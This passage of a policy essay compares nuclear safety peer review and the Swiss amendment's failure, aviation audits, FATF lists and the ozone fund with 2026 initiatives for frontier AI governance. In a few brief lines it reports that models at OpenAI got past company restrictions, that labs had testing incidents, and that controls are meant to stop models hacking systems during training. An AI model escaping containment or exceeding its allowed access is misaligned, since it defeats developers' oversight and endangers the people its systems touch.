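Japan joined the convention in 1995 and took part in all four review meetings before the accident. From 2001 its regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the economy ministry, which had another agency that promoted energy use. The minister, rather than NISA, issued and revoked licences. Japan's national reports stressed NISA's independence, but NISA had asked power companies to have people ask pro-nuclear questions at public seminars. Čavoški concludes that Japan breached its duty to separate regulation from promotion.

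NISA was also lenient with the companies. The ministry learned in 2000 that TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plants, had falsified inspection records, but the public didn't hear about it until two years later. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an official inquiry found that NISA had told operators they needn't consider a complete loss of power at a plant, and then asked them to write the justification for this.

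In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. TEPCO, the plant's operator, had prepared for waves of up to 5.7 metres and had put most of the emergency generators low in the buildings. Waves of 14 to 15 metres flooded all but one of the generators, and three reactors melted down.

Foreign officials could hardly have predicted the waves. Japanese seismologists disagreed about whether a large tsunami could start off the coast of Fukushima, and TEPCO had put the chance of one larger than the plant was designed to withstand at about one in 10,000 a year. But foreign officials could see from Japan's own reports which ministry NISA belonged to. An IAEA team that reviewed Japan's nuclear regulation in 2007 raised doubts about NISA's independence, and Japan didn't act on its recommendations. A Japanese regulator admitted in 2016 that the government had also ignored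 what the team said about plant inspections.

The debates at the review meetings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how hard other governments pressed Japan. Any pressure they applied did not bring about the separation that the treaty had required all along. NISA stayed in the economy ministry until September 2012, when Japan responded to the Fukushima disaster by replacing it with a new authority under the environment ministry.

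Čavoški judges the convention's monitoring ineffective, partly because the reviewers are government officials, although the IAEA's own safety advisers had recommended independent experts. Officials may avoid criticizing other countries because their own will be reviewed too. But this is a lawyer's assessment of one country after an accident, and reviews elsewhere may have prompted improvements that went unnoticed because no accident occurred. It would be hard to prove whether the reviews helped, since countries also changed their rules in response to accidents, their own inspectors and, in Europe, EU law.

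The Chernobyl-type reactors that caused the original worry suggest that other pressures can do more than the Convention. Lithuania closed its two in 2004 and 2009 because the EU had made this a condition of membership. Russia, which wasn't trying to join the EU, was still running several in the 2020s.

### An amendment becomes a declaration

After Fukushima, the parties tightened the review process fairly quickly, at an extraordinary meeting in August 2012, 17 months after the accident. According to the IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012), they agreed that future national reports should cover how each country protects its regulator from undue influence and how it takes IAEA standards into account. Switzerland and Russia also proposed changes to the treaty itself, and the meeting passed their proposals to a working group.

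In December 2013 Switzerland formally proposed an amendment to the Convention. It would have required countries to design and build nuclear plants so that even an accident wouldn't contaminate the surrounding land for a long time. Countries would also have had to apply this aim to existing plants to identify improvements.

The second requirement was the expensive one. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* quotes Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, as saying that many countries feared "massive cost increases" from refitting older plants. He also thought some governments would have found it very hard to get a changed treaty through their parliaments. A senior American official argued instead that ratifying an amendment would distract countries from the effort to get everyone to take part. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian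 Opposition* reported that Russia also opposed the amendment.

The treaty allows two-thirds of the parties to adopt an amendment, which then binds only the countries that ratify it. The supporters could therefore have tried to go ahead without the United States and Russia. But the February 2015 conference had decided to work by consensus. Its president, Rafael Grossi, warned that a "two tiered" system would be a clear loss, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015).

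The parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It keeps much of the Swiss aim for new plants. For existing plants, it says governments should look for improvements that serve the same aim and make those that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The declaration isn't legally binding, and its principles are meant to guide the parties only "as appropriate". Wanner said that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved.

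That may be too gloomy. The declaration also made its principles a regular subject of the reviews, so governments have to explain what they are doing about old plants. In 2026 the parties found that national reports confirmed "continued alignment" with the principles. But governments write their own reports, as Japan did when it described NISA.

### Who takes part?

The convention has grown from 75 parties in 2012 to 98, of which 37 have nuclear plants that are running, under construction or permanently shut down. India, which had been running reactors since 1969, joined only in 2005, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Safety Convention and Joint Convention Membership*. Iran has not joined, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, about 15 years after its Bushehr plant started up in an earthquake zone on the Gulf coast. It belongs to the two treaties of 1986,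 so it has to warn its neighbours of an accident that could affect them, but it doesn't have to answer their questions about how it prevents accidents.

The 13 parties that sent no report in 2026 have no nuclear power plants, so their failure to report added little to the danger. Lapses by countries that have or are building plants matter more. China's report was late, Mexico asked no questions, and Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, didn't answer the questions it received. According to the summary, a relatively high number of parties met their review obligations only in part, and the presidents of the two previous meetings had noted a similar problem.

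In 2026 Ukraine also reported that it couldn't fully ensure safety because it had lost control of its Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces have occupied since 2022. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blamed Russia for preventing Ukraine from regulating the plant. Russia is also a party to the convention, but the other parties had no means of making it leave the plant.

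The meeting's other results were modest. The parties will report next time on shared problems such as staff shortages, extreme weather and the use of AI in nuclear safety work. They also asked for a survey of how well the review process works. ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* reported that France, Japan and Canada wanted a discussion of which new kinds of reactor the convention should cover. It currently covers only civil plants on land, which excludes a reactor on a barge. The parties agreed to consider how to have this discussion before their next review meeting, in April 2029.

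### Operators who inspect each other

The companies that run nuclear plants conduct their own reviews through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in 1989, also because of Chernobyl. WANO sends teams of engineers from other companies to a plant for a couple of weeks to watch the staff at work, examine equipment and procedures, and tell the managers what to improve. After Fukushima, WANO decided to review each plant at least every four years instead of every six.

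These visits correct a weakness of the convention, because its reviewers read a government's account of its regulations and don't have to see a control room. An experienced operator can notice that a pump is badly maintained or that junior staff are afraid to contradict their boss. But WANO can't revoke a licence, and it keeps its reports confidential. TEPCO was a member before the Fukushima accident, so peer review by companies didn't prevent it either. WANO set up a commission to learn from the accident, and many governments told the 2012 meeting that they were acting on its recommendations.

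WANO works as well as it does partly because nuclear companies need one another to be careful. Most sell electricity in separate markets, so a Spanish operator loses nothing by helping a Korean one. But it could lose a great deal if the Korean plant had an accident, as German companies did when their government responded to Fukushima by deciding to close all of Germany's reactors.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

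AI developers share some of this interest, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in also helped Anthropic find its own incidents. But the leading developers compete for the same customers worldwide. If engineers from Anthropic spent two weeks inside OpenAI, they might learn how to contain tests better, but would probably also learn what OpenAI was about to release. WANO's method might still work for a narrow subject such as the barriers around a test environment, especially if the visitors came from an organisation that doesn't build models.

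A nuclear plant also stays where it was built. Neighbouring governments know where it is, and the host country can shut it down. A model's weights can leave the country for good if thieves copy them or the developer publishes them. The host country would then be responsible for something it no longer controls, a little like Ukraine. The convention also requires consultation with countries "in the vicinity" of a new plant, which for a model that could cause a global catastrophe would mean every country.

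Security also makes national reports on AI harder to write. A government can explain how its reactors survive a loss of power without revealing where the guards stand, and the convention lets it keep such details secret. For a frontier model, protection against theft is a large part of safety. An American report that described the weak points in a laboratory's security would help Chinese spies, but if it left them out, other governments would learn little about one of the main dangers.

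AI safety standards are also much less mature than nuclear standards were when governments adopted the convention. By then, reactors had been supplying electricity for about 40 years, and the IAEA had published its safety fundamentals the year before. The convention requires plants to use technology that is "proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis". Nobody has experience with a model more capable than any before it, and today's evaluations are a poor substitute for that experience.

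This matters less for some duties. A government can license large training runs, make developers report incidents and plan for an emergency without a reliable test for dangerous abilities. It can also separate regulation from promotion straight away, and Japan's experience suggests it should. Britain set up its AI Security Institute, which isn't a regulator, inside the department that also promotes British technology. The EU's AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which runs programmes to help European AI companies grow.

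The convention's slow pace is a more serious problem. If an AI convention had followed the nuclear calendar, governments would have finished their review in April 2026, just before models at OpenAI began to get past the company's restrictions. Their next regular meeting would be in April 2029. An extraordinary meeting might come sooner, but the one after Fukushima took 17 months to arrange. The IAEA also usually takes two to three years to publish each of its detailed standards.

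The convention allows at most three years between meetings, but governments could choose a much shorter interval for AI. (The parties to the convention went six years without a review after the pandemic led them to combine those due in 2020 and 2023.) With so few host countries, there would be far fewer important reports to read, so a review every six months seems feasible. Developers could report serious incidents within days, without waiting for a meeting.

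But if few countries host frontier training, few can review it as peers. A French nuclear regulator can question a Canadian one as a colleague who does the same job and has no great stake in the answer. On frontier training, the United States and China would be each other's only real peers, and each would suspect the other of trying to learn its secrets. Britain's institute and a few others could ask good technical questions, but they depend on American developers for access to the models they test. Independent experts, whom the IAEA's advisers wanted for the nuclear reviews, would therefore be more necessary for AI but harder to find.

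### Easy to agree on, hard to strengthen

The convention is an attractive model because governments accepted it. They finished the text only about three years after deciding to draft it, and nearly all the countries with nuclear power eventually joined, including rivals such as India and Pakistan. The convention leaves each government in charge of its own nuclear industry. A similar arrangement for AI might suit the United States, which opposes international regulation of AI but might agree to describe its own rules. It might also suit China, which already places legal duties on its AI developers.

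An AI convention could do some good even without penalties. If it required countries to report on their licensing of large training runs, an American official would have to write that no federal licence exists. Officials from Brazil or Kenya could then ask how the United States knows which dangerous runs are under way, which they have no regular occasion to do now.

The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would go much further, because a country that failed its review would lose access to other members' markets and chips. Japan could ignore the IAEA's advice in 2007 without immediate penalty. Under a system like theirs, it might have lost a good part of its export trade for doing the same. Such a penalty would give members a strong reason to comply, but it would also strongly discourage countries from signing.

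Even the weaker version would probably be harder to agree on for AI than it was for reactors. By 1994 most countries with nuclear plants already had a licensing law and a regulator, so they could join without changing much. The United States, however, would have to create a licensing system for frontier training. If negotiators dropped that requirement to get its signature, the treaty would mostly require what host countries already do, and a country with lax safety practices could join without improving them.

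The Swiss amendment suggests that governments shouldn't count on signing a weak AI agreement now and strengthening it later. The parties had just watched the worst nuclear accident in 25 years, Switzerland had drafted a remedy, and two-thirds of those voting had agreed to hold a conference on it. They still ended up with a declaration instead of an amendment, because the countries with the most old reactors had the most to lose from a stricter rule. AI developers and their governments will likewise have more to protect once they have built their data centres and written their own rules. It would be wiser to put the essential duties into the first text, along with a way to update the technical details without every parliament's approval.

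## What has raised the lowest standard in other shared dangers?

Governments have raised the lowest standard of protection against several international dangers by paying the countries that lagged behind, threatening to restrict their trade, or both. The right remedy depended on whether a country was unwilling to act, was unsure that others would do their part, or lacked resources such as money and trained inspectors. The nuclear convention relies mostly on peer review, which does little to solve any of these problems, while four other campaigns used stronger measures.

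| Danger | What the laggards mainly lacked | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Means | Foreign money and vaccine | Eradicated |
| Unsafe airlines | Means, and some will | Audits, help and lost routes | Better oversight in many countries |
| Money laundering | Will | Public lists that frighten investors | Many new laws, disputed effect on crime |
| Damage to the ozone layer | All three | Limits on trade, and a fund | Nearly complete phase-out |

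The AI commitments of late 2026 use some of the same methods, including outside audits, but so far they have no penalties.

### Paying to end smallpox

In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its final campaign against smallpox, the disease was killing about two million people a year. Rich countries had got rid of it at home but kept vaccinating, because a traveller could bring it back. The United States spent about $150 million on this protection in 1968, and nine Americans died that year from complications of the vaccine.

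The smallpox campaign cost about $300 million over 13 years. Foreign donors paid roughly $98 million, and the countries that still had smallpox paid the rest. The donors' total was less than the United States had been spending every year to protect itself from the disease. The last natural case was a hospital cook in Somalia in 1977, after which every country could stop vaccinating.

Ethiopia, one of the last countries with smallpox, had few health workers and a mild strain that killed far fewer people than malaria did, so it had good reason to spend its own money on malaria. Like hilly West with its dike, Ethiopia gained less from the common effort than its neighbours did, so it made sense for them to pay for the work there. Outside funding also suited smallpox because the vaccine was cheap, one dose protected people for years, and the spending could stop once the disease was gone.

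Although eradicating smallpox was a bargain, WHO's members approved the campaign's budget in 1966 by a margin of only two votes. Money was also not enough by itself, since Somali officials hid cases and WHO's teams had to search for them. The campaign against polio has cost more than $20 billion since 1988, but the wild virus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, partly because militants had killed vaccinators and the Taliban had restricted their work.

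### Audits with routes at stake

The 1944 treaty on civil aviation contains a form of equivalence. A country must recognise another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if the rules behind them meet or exceed the international minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The benchmark is therefore that minimum rather than the importing country's own level of protection.

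For decades nobody checked systematically whether countries met the standard. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States. If a regulator fails, the airlines it oversees can't add American routes, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights as their own. ICAO made its own audits compulsory for all members in 1999, but it can't ground airlines.

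Thailand's case shows how audits, flight restrictions and outside help work together. ICAO's auditors found serious faults in its licensing of airlines in early 2015. By the end of March, Japan and South Korea had blocked new Thai flights, and the FAA lowered Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand replaced its regulator, brought in advisers from Britain's aviation authority and re-examined its international airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but Thailand didn't regain the top FAA rating until 2025. Thailand had too few inspectors, and it had let its airlines grow without hiring more. The advisers helped make up for the shortage, and the threat to tourism helped push the government to address it.

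These restrictions are easy to sustain because they protect the country that imposes them. A plane that doesn't fly to Los Angeles can't crash there, so the United States can credibly threaten to restrict flights without a treaty. A country that refuses a frontier model gets much less protection, so it has less reason to go without the model.

Aviation's system has done less to correct its leading member, the United States. The country had scored well in ICAO's audits, and others relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, but the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. Faulty flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. China, the EU and many others grounded the plane before the FAA did.

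### Lists that frighten banks

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It writes standards against money laundering and sends officials from other countries to evaluate how each country applies them. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and the worst on a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors become wary of the country. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This gives governments a strong reason to pass the laws FATF asks for. By FATF's own count, the share of countries with satisfactory rules rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

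It is much less clear whether those rules reduced the crime. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. The policy researcher Ronald Pol calculated in 2020 that businesses spend over a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recover from criminals. Defenders of the rules can reply that seizures don't measure deterrence. Neither figure counts a drug dealer who keeps cash in a cellar because banks ask questions, and nobody knows how much money criminals would launder without the rules.

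A field experiment gives better evidence about compliance. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies, and sent emails to about 3,700 firms around the world that provide this service. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification. Tax havens had been under international pressure for years, and firms there followed the identification rule more often than firms in the United States and other rich countries.

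So the pressure seems to have worked on small financial centres, which had lacked the will to change because secrecy was profitable. It worked less well on the countries that ran the system. In 2016, FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but never put it on a list.

The lists reward countries for what evaluators can easily check, and it is easier to check that a law exists than that bank clerks ask the right questions. Since 2013, FATF has tried to correct this by rating results as well as laws. An AI treaty could easily have the same problem if it graded countries on whether they had a licensing law.

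### A fund and a closed market

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the upper-atmosphere ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. When governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, manufacturers in rich countries feared losing business to factories in countries outside the treaty. Poorer countries didn't want to pay for a problem they had hardly caused.

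The treaty dealt with the first worry by limiting trade with outsiders. Its parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993, and also restricted products that contained CFCs. South Korea, which exported refrigerators, joined in 1992, partly to keep its markets. A country that stayed outside could avoid the limits by showing that it met the treaty's requirements.

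The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that this wasn't practical, because the goods carried too little trace of the process. A condition on how a developer trains a model would face the same difficulty.

The parties created a fund for poorer countries in 1990 and gave them ten extra years to comply. The fund began with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty, which both did by 1992. It has since received about $5 billion. Every country in the UN has joined the treaty, and they have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

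Each part of the package addressed a different problem. The fund gave China and India the means to join and a reason to do so. The trade limits assured manufacturers that foreign rivals couldn't take their customers by staying out, and put pressure on countries that could join but didn't want to.

The treaty had advantages that one on AI might lack. Affordable substitutes appeared quickly, and air sampling can reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. A secret AI training run emits nothing that stations in other countries could use to detect it.

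### What the AI commitments promise

Three initiatives from the autumn of 2026 try to raise standards for frontier AI. None has legal force.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call | UN Secretary-General's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has made a promise? | Six American companies | Some governments and companies, without the United States or China at its launch | Nobody yet |
| Does it cover development? | Yes, training as well as deployment | Yes, including internal use | Governments would have to decide |
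| Does it set a minimum standard? | Companies promise minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | No, it relies on national standards | It asks governments to agree on one |
| What happens to those who fall short? | No legal penalty | No penalty | No penalty |

Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to which the others report. The controls should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, including during training. By the time of the signing, Meta had also disclosed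 a testing incident like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* on 6 December.

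This is a little like ICAO's audits without the FAA's restrictions. The company chooses its auditor, the auditor reports to the company's board, and the company doesn't lose customers over a bad report. The government's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents and warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

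The accord could still help developers that lack assurance that their rivals will be careful. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). An executive who would be careful if rivals were too can learn something from a rival's published audit. Executives who want to go faster whatever the others do need a different remedy. Public statements don't reliably show which kind an executive is, since an executive can call for everyone to slow down without committing to do so.

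The accord also doesn't cover some developers. Amazon, the developer of Ergo, isn't one of the six, and neither is Microsoft or any Chinese company.

Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's list a day later included Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were absent at the launch (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026), although the US Treasury Secretary had joined the discussions.

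The text is fairly strong on development. In the version the Government of the Netherlands published, developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control "including during training and internal use", which would cover an unreleased prototype. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. But a government with no standards gives its developers nothing to comply with, so this promise is weakest in the most lenient host country.

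Macron has said that accepting the Call's principles should be a condition of market access, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That would make the Call more like the ozone treaty, with its trade limits. To work in the same way, the Call would need duties precise enough for an outsider to show that it was meeting them, and support from enough large markets to make staying out expensive.

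UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest proposal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, when he asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", and gave aviation as an example of a technology that people trust because its makers are held to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the idea. According to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, international regulation is little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead.

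Of the three initiatives, only the UN's includes help for poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in these countries' AI capacity, and that participants proposed regional pools of computing power. This could help Barbados test whether a medical chatbot works safely for its patients. It would do little about the risks from frontier training, because the two main hosts of that training don't lack money.

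A fund might be more useful for countries that may host frontier training next. China and India used relatively few CFCs when the ozone fund began, and donors were paying largely to prevent future growth. Donors could likewise pay for inspectors in countries that are planning large data centres, on condition that those countries license frontier training before it starts. The inspectors would cost little compared with the data centres, though a rich newcomer such as the United Arab Emirates would need a different incentive.

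Money or the threat of lost trade probably won't persuade the United States as easily as it persuaded Thailand. The ozone case suggests that domestic rules could help instead. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and by 1986 its CFC manufacturers, who expected more rules at home, supported international limits that would also bind their foreign competitors. American AI companies that have to pay for serious audits may come to want their Chinese rivals to face them too, but only if the audits are a noticeable expense.
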